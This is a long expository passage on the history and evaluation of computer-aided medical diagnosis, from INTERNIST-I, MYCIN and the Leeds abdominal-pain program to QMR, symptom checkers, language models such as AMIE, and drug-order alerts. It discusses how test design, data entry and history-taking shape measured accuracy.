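INTERNIST-I was built to name diseases, so testing it required cases with known diagnoses. Miller and colleagues took them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital where a physician, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before the pathologist gives the answer. They used cases from 1969 because they had not run any from that year during development. Of the 42 they reviewed, they dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the patient's major diagnoses. The other 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them.

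A diagnosis counted as correct if the program or physician stated it firmly or ranked it first among the diagnoses still under consideration.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

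The program, which used a simple points system, found 58% of the diagnoses, while the clinicians found 65% and the discussants 81%. The program was also right in seven situations where the clinicians or the discussant had failed.

Dropping the 23 cases was a reasonable way to test the reasoning method alone, but a physician with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the knowledge base covers the disease. If all 42 cases had been included, the program would have missed at least 23 more diagnoses. Members of the project had also read the final diagnoses before anybody entered a case. Someone then had to translate each case into the program's vocabulary, and a person who knows the diagnosis may unintentionally choose terms that help the program reach it.

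The builders concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use, and the test showed them why. In one case the program could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis. It also had no way to represent the order of events. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, gives the example of appendicitis. The pain typically starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, and fever follows. A patient with Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, might have the same pains and fever in a different order over a much longer time. The program would receive almost the same list of findings for both patients, differing only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic".

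Pople set out to build a successor that could handle time, anatomy and severity. Myers calculated that he had spent ten years' work on the old knowledge base and said he did not have the hundred more that the new one would need.

### Abdominal pain at Leeds and elsewhere

Between January and December 1971, de Dombal's team tested its program on 304 people admitted to one surgical unit in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a surgeon in training, examined each patient, and the team entered his findings into the computer without showing the surgeons the program's diagnosis. The final diagnosis usually came from an operation. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior surgeon to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). The surgeons mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 27 patients, and the program made the same mistake in 6.

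This test was stricter than INTERNIST-I's in one respect. The team counted ten cases as failures of the program even though eight of the patients had conditions outside its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and the surgeons could not agree on the findings to enter for the other two. But the subject was easier, because more than 95% of the patients fell under seven headings and about half had non-specific pain.

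*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial in which doctors were given the program. The trial compared 4,075 patients seen at British hospitals before the system arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards at eight hospitals. Junior doctors filled in a structured form for each patient, and a desktop computer compared the findings with those of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. The accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%.

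Even 65.3% is less impressive than it sounds. At the three hospitals where the computer stood in an emergency department that handled admissions, about 63% of patients had non-specific pain, so a doctor could have come close to that score by writing "non-specific pain" for everybody. Adams and colleagues also measured what happened to patients. Among those with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. If doctors had simply become more willing to operate, the share of burst appendixes would have fallen, but the number of these unnecessary operations would have risen. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

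The program's own accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 91.8% at Leeds. The figure excludes patients whose diagnoses the doctors considered too obvious to run through the computer, but including them raised it only to a little over 70%. A Bayesian program's accuracy depends on the quality of the examination findings entered. Adams and colleagues thought their results differed from the original ones because registrars had supplied these findings at Leeds, while more junior doctors did so in the new trial.

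### The computer or the form

If the program was scarcely more accurate than the doctors using it, its calculations may not explain why they improved so much. To fill in the form, they had to ask every patient the same questions, and some of them also received reports on how often they had been right. Either could make a junior doctor's diagnoses more accurate on its own.

Four of the hospitals tried to separate the effects of forms, computers and feedback by dividing 112 doctors into groups. Forms alone raised initial diagnostic accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with a computer raised it to 64.8%. With feedback as well, average accuracy was at least 68% at every hospital. In a statistical analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally to the improvement.

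In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), the public health physician Graham Sutton accepted that patients did better after the system arrived but attributed much of the effect to structured forms and some to feedback. He complained of poor trial design, selective reporting and "statistical naivety" in the field, and wanted future work to leave the computer out. He also tested a program of this kind on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65% (Sutton, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, 1989). He concluded that Bayesian programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

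That conclusion goes a little further than the figures. A second opinion that is worse on average can still help if it catches different mistakes, and the group comparison suggests that the computer added something. But Sutton was probably right about much of the benefit. A longer series of 552 patients at Leeds supports his view. During that trial, the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then gradually rose towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. For at least the first 304 patients, the surgeons made their diagnoses without seeing the computer's. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from doctors examining patients more carefully while their accuracy was being measured.

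The distinction matters to a hospital deciding what to buy, since a paper form is cheap, and to anyone who expects the benefit to last after the researchers leave. In the 1986 trial, doctors used the computer themselves in fewer than half of the cases where they were encouraged to, and a research assistant ran it for them in nearly a third. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced such a system in 1987. Twelve months later, only two still used it routinely.

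### The commercial programs

INTERNIST-I was slow to use, which accuracy figures did not measure. According to Miller, a single case took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes. He and his colleague Fred Masarie came to reject the early builders' model of diagnosis, in which the program took in the whole case and delivered a diagnosis like an oracle. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990), they argued that this ambitious model had helped keep such programs out of general use. Physicians rarely lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and they may want help with only one part of it. The Pittsburgh group therefore turned its knowledge base into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a personal-computer program that could answer narrower questions in seconds or minutes, such as which diseases resemble gout.

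By the early 1990s QMR had several commercial rivals. In *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner's team compared it with three of them, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs, and none was best on every measure.

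On average, the experts also considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, so a list of 20 would include roughly four to seven worth thinking about. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. However, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but agreed were relevant. Myers had wanted to give busy practitioners this kind of help, but they would benefit only if they could pick those two diagnoses out of the list.

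Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested whether two programs, Iliad and QMR, could improve clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 216 faculty internists, senior residents and final-year medical students, in equal numbers, at three academic medical centres that had not helped to develop the programs. Each participant was trained on one of the programs and worked on nine difficult cases based on real patients, writing a ranked list of diagnoses before using the program and another afterwards.

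The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of participants' lists before they consulted the program and 45.4% afterwards. After using it, participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, a net gain of 115. Students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than Iliad. Nobody reviewed the cases a second time without a program, so part of the gain may have come from reconsidering them.

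### Questions to ask of a test

A diagnostic program's measured accuracy can depend on who chose the test cases and how. Published puzzles are convenient because their answers are known, and researchers still use them. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with the language model ChatGPT-4 on 201 cases from the same journal that had supplied the cases for INTERNIST-I. But a program that does well on rare diseases may do badly with ordinary patients, most of whom have common complaints or nothing serious. *Computer-Assisted Adult Medical Diagnosis*, an early evaluation of Meditel, used both conference cases and consecutive patients admitted with undiagnosed illness, who are closer to what a hospital would face. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs,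 1999) sorted its written cases by difficulty and by how much good information the program could offer. Sorting cases this way can show where a program helps, which a single average hides.

Test results can also depend on who enters the findings, because a program's builders know which terms it responds to and ordinary users do not. Miller recalls that when the Pittsburgh group taught QMR to physicians at medical meetings, even highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They needed to sit at the keyboard with an experienced user beside them. Accuracy measured with an expert user at the keyboard is therefore an upper estimate of what a hospital would get.

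What counts as a correct answer can affect a score more than which program is being tested. Miller and his co-authors gave INTERNIST-I no credit for a correct diagnosis that it ranked second. By contrast, *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* (2021) found four comparable studies of general diagnostic programs, all of which counted a program as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in its top 20 or 30. When *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (2016) pooled the published tests, Meditel retrieved the correct diagnosis 81% of the time, DXplain 68%, QMR 64% and Iliad 62%. But Iliad's results varied so much between studies that its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 86%. Ranking programs by such figures means little unless they were tested on the same cases under the same rules.

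In the tests of MYCIN and INTERNIST-I, the first Leeds trial and the 1994 comparison, researchers scored only the program's answers. Friedman scored the answers of physicians using a program, which improved by about six percentage points.

The hardest thing to establish is whether patients did better. Among these tests, only the abdominal-pain trials tried, by counting burst appendices and needless operations. Measuring this requires following patients after they leave, because a wrong diagnosis may not come to light for days. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) describes a recent trial that did so. In four Swiss emergency departments, physicians diagnosed patients with complaints such as abdominal pain, fever or fainting, with or without a computer's list of possible causes. The researchers followed the patients for 14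 days and recorded any later diagnosis for the same complaint. If a patient sent home with "stomach upset" came back with appendicitis, that would count against the physician who made the first diagnosis, whether or not the physician had used the computer.

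## Taking the history and entering the findings

The programs described so far reasoned about findings that a person had already collected, put into words and typed in. In most of the tests, that person worked from a physician's notes or a written case. How much of the diagnostic work was done before the program started depends largely on how much the history contributes to a diagnosis.

### How much the history contributes

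Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, measured how much each of these contributed in a weekly general medical clinic. For four months the physicians filled in a form at each stage of a new patient's first visit. They first recorded the general practitioner's diagnosis from the patient's letter. They then took the history and named up to three possible diagnoses, dividing ten points among these and "don't know" to show how confident they were. A typical entry gave angina six points and a hiatus hernia four. They scored the diagnoses again after examining the patient, and two months later the researchers looked up the clinic's final diagnosis.

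In 66 of the 80 patients, the physician reached the final diagnosis from the letter and the history. The examination was useful in making the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests changed it in seven. After the interview, the physician had almost no idea what was wrong with eight patients. The examination explained two of these cases and a test explained one, but the other five patients still had no definite physical cause two months later. Physicians ordered an average of 5.5 tests per patient whether or not they were confident of the diagnosis.

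Later studies had similar results. When internists repeated the exercise with another 80 outpatients, the history led to the diagnosis in 61, the examination in 10 and tests in 9. Their confidence in the correct diagnosis averaged 7.1 out of 10 after the history, 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests, so the later stages still helped to exclude other diseases. In *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of the 98 patients who were diagnosed. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* reports that physicians often thought of the correct diagnosis from very limited information, and that the examination and urgent tests were more useful for ruling out alternatives.

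The figure of 66 out of 80 probably overstates what the history contributes. In 37 patients the final diagnosis matched the one in the general practitioner's letter, and that doctor may well have examined the patient before writing it. Hampton and colleagues also left out 40 patients sent to the clinic with high blood pressure, because a doctor had already found it by measuring. Counting those 40 as diagnoses made by examination would lower the history's share to 55%. Since the final diagnosis came from the clinic's records, a physician who held on to a wrong first impression for two months would also have been counted as right.

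The share also depends on the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms, of whom only 41% had a correct diagnosis after the history. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their result beyond a clinic for fairly non-urgent complaints, because physical signs may be all-important in an emergency. The schoolteacher with fever, headache and a stiff neck is such a case. Her history makes meningitis a possibility, but doctors need the examination and a spinal fluid test to distinguish it from influenza.

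### From a complaint to a finding

Somebody has to translate what the schoolteacher says into the program's terms before the program can use it. INTERNIST-I and its successor QMR eventually had about 5,000 findings. According to Miller, each finding's name gave the site first, then the nature of the finding, then any details, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". A user with a written case had to find the entries that matched it.

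The schoolteacher says she feels terrible and cannot bear the light. The physician has to ask what she means by "feels terrible", which is not a finding in this sense. Her dislike of light could be a sign of irritated membranes around the brain, but a physician who already suspects migraine might record it as a feature of the headache or not record it. "Stiff neck" may mean that her neck aches when she turns her head, which is common in influenza, or that the physician could not bend it forward. If she was shivery on Friday and the headache began on Saturday, one clinician may enter a two-day illness and another a one-day illness.

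These choices can greatly change the result, even when the patient is the same and the arithmetic is correct. With the invented figures used earlier, a stiff neck raised the probability of bacterial meningitis from 0.5% to about 17%. If a second physician examines the same woman and enters the neck as normal, the probability falls to about 0.1%, because only 1 of the roughly 976 patients without a stiff neck has the disease. If the physician leaves the entry blank, the probability stays at 0.5%.

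Such disagreements are common even among specialists. Volpp, Ware and Neelon, in *Observer variability in the pulmonary examination*, report an experiment in which two lung physicians and two medical students, all blindfolded, each twice examined 31 patients with abnormal lungs. The examiners contradicted their own earlier findings 11% to 26% of the time, and the specialists did so more often than the students. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.20 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The blindfolds hid clues such as the patient's colour and effort in breathing, so ordinary examinations may be somewhat more consistent. But a program that receives "crackles at the left base" has no information about whether another examiner would have heard them.

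*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on MYCIN, lists the ways in which observers go wrong, from ticking the wrong box to choosing words poorly. MYCIN's builders used redundancy to deal with these errors. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so if one entry is wrong or missing, the other may still lead the program to the right conclusion. Redundancy works well for scattered mistakes, but less well when the person entering the findings has already settled on a diagnosis such as migraine and leaves out whatever does not fit, because the errors then all favor that diagnosis.

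MYCIN also could not always detect impossible entries. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered, as a trick, that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Users without medical training found similar faults by accident. The builders had assumed that users would be cooperative and knowledgeable, which in practice meant physicians with time to type.

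### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The Stanford team had intended from the beginning to test MYCIN on hospital wards. It stopped developing the program in 1978 without doing so, even though specialists had rated MYCIN's advice on meningitis as highly as that of their Stanford colleagues. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the same book, says that the program was fully operational and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra work. The team decided against the test because it expected physicians to reject the program for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

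One reason was that most doctors seemed satisfied with the antibiotics they chose, although the team had good evidence that they often chose badly. Doctors at a teaching hospital such as Stanford's may have needed the program less than others, and they did not want it. The builders ended up designing for physicians outside the universities, whom they did not meet day to day.

A physician who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer what were usually 50 or 60 questions. The number grew as the team added knowledge, and in the builders' experience few physicians wanted to type anything. Many of the questions asked for laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. The team considered running cables between the machines but could not justify the expense for a research program, and the research computer would still have been too unreliable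 for a hospital. When many people were using it, there were long pauses between questions, and a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. The schoolteacher should get her first antibiotic within an hour, and on a busy day her physician could have spent that whole hour at the terminal. A telephone call to a specialist would have been quicker, and the builders thought most clinicians would prefer it.

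Because MYCIN used backward chaining, the physician also could not volunteer a fact. If the schoolteacher mentioned that a pupil in her class had just gone into hospital with meningitis, her physician would want to begin with that, but would have had to wait for MYCIN to ask. The builders argued that volunteering was logically unnecessary, because MYCIN eventually asked about everything relevant under its rules, but they admitted that physicians found the wait irritating. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that let the user begin by describing the patient in a few sentences. The facts it extracted were mostly correct, but it missed many others, and the team never built it into MYCIN.

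MYCIN was also losing two of its medical collaborators, Victor Yu and Stanton Axline, who were leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for more kinds of infection. Government agencies with clinical interests wanted finished programs to send to hospitals, and seemed to think that copying sentences out of textbooks would produce the rules. Other agencies accepted that research was still necessary, but the team could not persuade them to fund medical and computing research together, and after the first three years only the computing side received grants. The team had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in new programs. MYCIN would have needed rewriting in another programming language to run on the smaller machines that hospitals could afford, and nobody wanted to do it.

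The program then went out of date. By 1983, drug companies had introduced the third-generation cephalosporins, a new group of antibiotics that changed the treatment of several common infections. One of them, ceftriaxone, is the drug the schoolteacher would probably receive today. If MYCIN had been left running on a ward with nobody maintaining its rules, it would have kept recommending the drugs of the 1970s.

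This is the builders' own account, and it is mostly a prediction, because physicians on the wards never had the chance to use MYCIN or refuse it. The team may have been too pessimistic, and researchers eager to start a new project have some reason to be pessimistic about the old one. But evidence from other programs suggests that the prediction was sound. INTERNIST-I needed 60 to 90 minutes for each case when it was tested, and most districts stopped using the abdominal-pain computers within a year. The builders said they had started out believing that the world would adopt a program that performed well on an important problem, a "better mousetrap" theory that they came to regard as naive.

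### What physicians said they wanted

The Stanford group had long assumed that physicians would accept a program if it could explain its reasoning. In 1980 it surveyed 146 physicians, and Teach and Shortliffe (1981) reported the results in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of the participants, 85 had enrolled in a short course on medical computing and 61 were other doctors connected with Stanford. They rated statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

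| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to speech and not require typing | 0.26 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 |
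| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

The physicians wanted a program to show its reasons but did not insist that it be perfect. On average, they doubted several dangers that others had predicted, thinking such programs unlikely to reduce the need for specialists, make physicians think like computers or waste their time. Of 17 possible harms, they considered only three likely: more government control of medicine, higher costs, and patients blaming the program for mistakes. Surgeons were less willing than other doctors to accept medical uses of computers. They approved about four of the eight uses in the survey, while physicians in general medical fields approved six.

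These answers do not fit MYCIN's history very well. MYCIN could already do what the physicians rated highest, since a user could type WHY or HOW at any point, but its builders still expected physicians to reject it because it was slow and required typing. The physicians surveyed gave those two inconveniences fairly low ratings. Most of them had probably never sat through a long consultation with a program, so they may have underrated how inconvenient it would be. More than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in computers. The survey is better evidence of what would make physicians trust a program than of what would make them keep using one.

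### ONCOCIN and the paper form

The group chose its next medical problem with MYCIN's failures in mind. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients enrolled in research protocols, detailed written plans that set the drugs, doses and tests for each visit. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the designers began in July 1979 by studying how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic. They showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience and revised the designs until everyone was satisfied. Physicians began using the program in May 1981.

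The physicians in this clinic already filled in a large paper flow sheet at every visit, with a column for each date. ONCOCIN put the flow sheet on a screen. After examining the patient, the physician entered the new column on a 21-key pad with the numbers arranged like a push-button telephone's. Only the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation treatment were required, and the physician could fill in the other entries in any order or leave them blank. While the physician typed, a second program worked out the treatment, so a recommendation was usually ready by the time the column was complete. The physician could then accept or change it. Physicians needed only half an hour of training, and each session took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced work they would otherwise have done by hand.

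The first version still annoyed physicians. It interrupted them to ask for facts that were not on the usual form, and it required a justification for trivial changes in dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team moved the extra questions to a later part of the form and made them optional, and stopped asking about small changes. The most popular addition was a printed note of the visit, which involved no medical reasoning. Physicians had asked for this feature, which saved them from dictating a note and immediately made the system more attractive to use. It also gave them a reason to enter the data carefully, because careless entries produced a poor note.

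ONCOCIN's success was limited. It covered only some of the clinic's patients, and its designers acknowledged that using it was still an exception to the daily routine. It also depended on a data manager, who trained the physicians, updated the computer records and helped whenever the system was running. More importantly, ONCOCIN did not diagnose anything. Its patients arrived with a known cancer and a written plan, and physicians filled in a short list of counts and side effects that the researchers running the protocol needed anyway. An emergency department has no equivalent form for the schoolteacher, because nobody knows which facts belong on it until somebody has talked to her. The Leeds abdominal-pain form came closest, but it worked for patients whom someone had already sorted by their main complaint.

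### The end of the "Greek oracle"

Entering the findings was also a burden with INTERNIST-I, which followed the "Greek oracle" model that Miller and Masarie later rejected. According to Miller's history of the project, a single case took a long time because the user had to translate it into the program's vocabulary, type it in, and then watch the program slowly work through its questions. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run a case.

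An oracle also wastes much of what the physician knows. After twenty minutes with a patient, a physician has impressions that no list of findings contains, such as how worried the patient's sister looked, and usually has a few diagnoses in mind. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, QMR's designers wanted to replace the oracle with a more interactive approach that the user controlled. QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top, when given just a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell level.

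Some of QMR's functions worked backward from a diagnosis to the findings. The physician could propose a disease, and the program would list which of the patient's findings the disease explained, which expected findings the patient did not have, and which findings nobody had mentioned but were worth checking. For a physician unsure about lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, the program could list the questions and examination findings most useful for confirming the diagnosis. The physician could then return to the bedside to check them. Using the program to improve the history is sensible if most diagnoses come from the history, but a person still has to take it.

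Miller described diagnosis as a process that begins with "a portion of the patient's life story" and continues as the disease develops. The story includes how the patient lived before the illness and how the patient understands it. Because a program receives only selected parts of that story, Miller thought it should support a clinician's judgement, not replace it. His argument was strong against INTERNIST-I but is weaker against a program that can talk to the patient.

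### Asking the patient directly

The idea of letting patients enter their own facts is as old as the field. Keeve Brodman's team at Cornell used outpatients' answers to a printed questionnaire. In the 1960s, Warner Slack and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had a computer conduct the interview. It displayed one question at a time, chose the next according to the answer, and printed a summary for the physician. History-taking occupies a large part of a physician's time, and hardly anyone had yet studied how reliable its results were.

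In a computer interview, every patient gets every question on the list, however late it is, and some patients may find it easier to tell a machine about drinking or sex. Asking the same questions every time seems valuable on its own, since the structured forms for abdominal pain made junior doctors more accurate even without a computer. But a patient who answers "yes" to a question about neck stiffness has only reported a sensation, and a long list of questions produces many such answers, so somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

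Symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask people about their symptoms, do part of that sorting. They suggest possible causes and advise whether to seek care. *Evaluation of Symptom Checkers for Self Diagnosis and Triage* (Semigran et al., 2015) tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes, and they put the correct diagnosis first about a third of the time. The researchers, not patients, entered the symptoms, so the study did not measure how well the checkers work when a frightened person has to choose between "headache" and "migraine" on a menu.

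With language models, users no longer had to select findings from a menu. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* gave ChatGPT 30 vignettes published in the *BMJ*, first with the history alone and then with everything else. ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis in 76.6% of cases from the history and 93.3% from all the information, quite close to what Hampton and colleagues had found among physicians. In one case of appendicitis, it diagnosed a stomach infection from the history alone and recognised a probable burst appendix only when it had the remaining findings. A patient typing at home could not correct a serious mistake like this, because the missing facts come from an examination and tests. ChatGPT was also given the histories as tidy summaries and did not have to obtain them itself.

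Google's AMIE is a language model trained to take a patient's history and reach a diagnosis through conversation. *Nature* published its main test in 2025. Actors playing patients had typed conversations with either AMIE or a primary care physician, without knowing which. Specialist physicians who reviewed the results judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate and rated it higher on most other measures, including several of communication. The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations, and it did about as well as it had from its own. This suggests that AMIE collected facts about as well as the physicians did and that its advantage came from interpreting them.

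No earlier program could have done nearly as well, and much of the complaint about MYCIN no longer applies, because the patient can volunteer anything, in any order, in ordinary words. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians, who rarely take a history by typing to a stranger. The actors also made the task easier than it is in a clinic, because they had learned which symptoms belonged to the case and answered clearly when asked. Real patients forget when the fever began, and some do not mention that they took leftover antibiotics because they think it is irrelevant.

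In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models and the others to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the models usually named a relevant condition. Participants using the same models did so far less often, and did no better than the control group. Some had given the model only some of the details. In other cases the model had suggested the right condition, but the participant did not pick it out from the rest.

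The participants were not ill and had the facts in writing, so a person with a real fever and headache might do worse, though a frightened person may also try harder than a volunteer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions before they answer. AMIE's results suggest that a system trained to lead the conversation can get more information from it than a general-purpose model that waits for the user. Still, the study shows that a model's score on a complete vignette can be a very poor predictor of how much it will help a person who has to supply the facts.

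### What the patient cannot type

Even a system that took a perfect history would need somebody in the room to collect some of the facts. The schoolteacher can report that her neck hurts, and she could try to touch her chin to her chest if a program asked her to. She could also press a glass against a rash and describe what she sees, or photograph it, if she has noticed the rash, but she cannot look at the back of her own eye. In Hampton's clinic, the patients whose diagnosis changed after the examination all had heart or circulation problems, and in several of them the history had pointed to the wrong disease. One patient whose history suggested heart failure from high blood pressure turned out to have a narrowed heart valve, which a physician suspects after listening to the chest.

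Physicians also learn from what a patient leaves out. If the schoolteacher hesitates before answering "no" to a question about pregnancy, or glances at her partner, the physician may ask the partner to wait outside and then repeat the question. A program that reads typed answers receives only the "no". Video and speech could give a program some of these signals, but it would still need to recognise that the answer was doubtful and find a tactful way to return to it. Other omissions are easier for a machine to catch, because a good questionnaire asks about things like leftover antibiotics every time, while a tired physician may forget.

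The hardest cases are patients who cannot give a history at all, such as small children and many people with dementia or a severe stroke. Meningitis can cause confusion within hours, so the schoolteacher who could have answered every question on Sunday evening may be unable to answer any by midnight, when her condition is most dangerous. The physician then has to work from the examination, the ambulance crew's notes, whatever a flatmate can remember, and the hospital's record, which lists a penicillin allergy but not that the reaction was a mild rash at the age of six.

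## Reminders, warnings and order checks

The most widespread decision support gives short advice when certain data enter a patient's record. It includes reminders about overdue tests, warnings about abnormal results and checks on drug orders. Unlike a MYCIN consultation, a reminder needs no extra typing, because the program reads facts that staff have already entered for other purposes. Its advice is also much narrower. A typical reminder concerns one drug, test or vaccine, and few name a disease.

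### One alert, step by step

Suppose the schoolteacher's physician orders ceftriaxone on the hospital's computer. The order triggers a program that checks whether her allergy list contains penicillin or a related drug. It does, so the program displays a warning that ceftriaxone is related to penicillin. The physician must then either cancel the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead. The physician already knows that her reaction was only a mild rash, and so overrides the alert, perhaps picking a reason from a menu.

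The program applied its rule correctly, but the alert was not useful. The same message might prevent serious harm to a patient whose throat had swollen after a dose of penicillin. A more precise rule could ignore mild reactions, but only if somebody had recorded their severity.

Some alerts help fill such gaps in the record. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* describes one at the University of Illinois hospital. When a clinician ordered certain drugs, the program checked whether the patient's list of current problems included a condition that the drug treats. If a clinician ordered metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose list did not include diabetes, the program offered one or more possible diagnoses. The clinician could select one, ignore the alert or cancel the order. Selecting diabetes added it to the list, where other rules could use it. The alert also gave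 clinicians who had confused metformin with a similarly named drug a chance to notice the mistake.

Reminders work in the same way, except that the event may simply be opening the record. *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare* tested a system in which a clinician who opened the record of a patient with type 2 diabetes might see a one-line note that kidney screening was due. Holding the cursor over the note showed that screening was due because nobody had tested the patient's urine for small amounts of protein in the past year.

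### HELP, McDonald's reminders and Arden Syntax

In the 1970s Homer Warner and his colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City developed HELP, a hospital record system with medical rules built in. When a new result arrived, HELP ran the rules that depended on it. A low potassium level, for example, could trigger a warning if the patient was taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low.

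The hospital later added an antibiotic adviser to HELP that did much of what MYCIN's builders had hoped their program would do on the wards. Evans and colleagues tested it in one intensive care unit (*A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*, 1998). In the two years before the program arrived, the unit treated 1,136 patients and had 206 mismatches between a patient's antibiotic and the laboratory's findings about which drugs would work. In the following year, it had 12 among 545 patients. The study had no control group, so other changes in the unit may have contributed to this very large drop.

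The physician Clement McDonald tested reminders in a controlled trial in Indianapolis, published in 1976. As Tang recounts in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, McDonald took 390 rules from the medical literature and added them to a clinic's record system. Before each visit, the computer printed any relevant suggestions for the physician, such as asking about a symptom, ordering a test or changing a treatment. One group of residents received the reminders for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. Physicians acted on the events covered by the rules about twice as often when they had reminders.

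McDonald concluded that the physicians had been overlooking things they already meant to do, and blamed human frailty rather than ignorance or greed. *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980) supports this. In this later experiment, some of the reminders included references to the medical literature, and copies of the articles were kept close at hand. The references made no significant difference to how often physicians responded, and did not lead them to read the articles. Physicians who had merely forgotten a test would not need an article about it, though they may also have been too busy to read. Tang thought physicians accepted the computer easily in this role because its advice matched their own intentions.

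Hospitals could not share the rules in the early systems, because each hospital had written them for its own computer. In 1989 researchers met at Arden Homestead, a conference centre in New York State, to agree on a common format, which became known as Arden Syntax. It stores each rule as a separate module, with labelled slots for the triggering event, the data needed, the logic and the resulting action. The standard did not make rules fully portable, because hospitals store the same data, such as a potassium result, under different names. A hospital that borrows a rule must rewrite the part that fetches the data to suit its own database, and check that the rule still means the same thing.

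### Checking drug orders

When a physician orders a drug on a computer, a warning can appear before the patient receives it. *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors* (Bates and colleagues, 1998) studied the change from paper to computer ordering at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The new system offered doses from a menu and checked for allergies and some drug interactions. Serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable drug injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.7 to 3.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

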